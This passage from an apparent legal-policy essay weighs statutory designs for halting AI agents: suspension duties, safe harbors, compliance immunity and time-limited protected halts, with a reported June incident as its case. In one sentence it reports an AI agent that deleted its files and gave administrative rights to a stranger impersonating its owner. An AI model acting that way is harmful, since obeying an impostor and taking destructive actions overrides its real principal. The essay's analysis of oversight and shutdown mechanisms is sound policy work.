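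But Amazon took its evidence to the government, which ordered the stop. An investor may find it easier to report a partner than to cut it off. If so, a suspension duty has an advantage over a safe harbor for providers that are also investors, because someone else makes the decision.

It is also unclear whether the June halt was justified. Cybersecurity experts later disputed Amazon's alarm, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), and Anthropic's dispute with the administration lasted 20 days. Anthropic argued that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. Officials who act within a day on one company's evidence have little time to get a second opinion. At a minimum, a provider that reports a danger should have to disclose its stake in the developer and any competing products. A court would need the same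 information to decide whether a voluntary halt was in good faith.

### A preparedness duty with a safe harbor

Lawmakers could pair the preparedness duty Perez proposes with a safe harbor for early action. This would mainly shorten the work that follows a decision. A prepared provider would know which machines belong to which customer, could isolate one of them, and would have someone on shift with the authority to do it. California's refinery rules offer a model for granting that authority. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, the state required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and let the operator in charge of the unit order one.

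Preparation also lets providers keep halts narrow. The June order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Commercial tools for narrower halts are starting to appear. Axios describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that can stop a single request, session or agent, or, in an emergency, a customer's entire account.

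The new risk is that someone will misuse the switch. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a 2026 Washington Examiner opinion piece, argues that mandated switches would themselves bring on a disaster. That seems overstated, but attackers do go after safety equipment. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. Perez also describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

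Perez would require the provider to authenticate every stop command and check that the sender has authority to give it, using systems the agent cannot reach. This protects against false orders, but less against false complaints, which anyone may send and a provider with a safe harbor may act on. Without a suspension duty, even a well-prepared provider could decide to do nothing.

### A suspension duty with compliance immunity

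Australia's statute combines a suspension duty with compliance immunity. This combination helps with reluctant providers, including those that would otherwise wait for a court to confirm the order, and lets officials act against several domestic companies at once. It does not shorten the first 50 hours or so in the table, when officials are still learning of the danger, deciding what to do and writing the order. It can also slow a willing provider that would rather wait for immunity than halt without it.

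Immunity also creates a risk of halts that are too broad or last too long. A provider that obeys is protected from liability, so it has no reason to object, and the officials don't pay for the customer's losses. To limit this risk, Perez would have each order state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that the company has met them. The June incident ended roughly that way, although no statute required it. Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the reported method. The government validated the classifier, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1.

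### A protected halt that lapses

Perez would make official orders expire after a short period unless officials renew them. Lawmakers could apply the same idea to a provider's own halt. The provider would disconnect the agent, report to the authority immediately and have legal protection for a fixed time. If an order confirmed the halt, the protection would continue as compliance immunity. Otherwise, the protection would end and the provider would have to reconnect the customer or rely on its contract.

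This would keep most of a safe harbor's speed while leaving the final decision to officials. On the table's assumptions, the agent would be offline after five hours. Officials would receive the provider's report then, and would need 24 hours to decide, 4.5 to write the order and 2 to deliver it. The order would arrive about 30 hours after the halt, so a 24-hour limit would be too short, while 48 hours would leave some margin. The provider would also have no reason to delay in the hope of receiving an order first.

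If officials miss the deadline, perhaps over a holiday weekend, the agent comes back online. A statute could prevent this by keeping the protection in force until the authority answers, but a slow authority could then leave an innocent customer offline for weeks. A fixed limit with one short extension seems the better compromise. A provider might also harass a rival with repeated 48-hour halts, so the law should not protect a second halt based on the same evidence.

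Officials may also confirm suspensions too readily, since they would take the blame if they let a dangerous agent restart, while few people would notice a small customer's losses. The customer should be able to ask for an early decision. An authorized security tester could probably settle the matter within an hour by showing its contract with the hospital, and should not have to wait two days.
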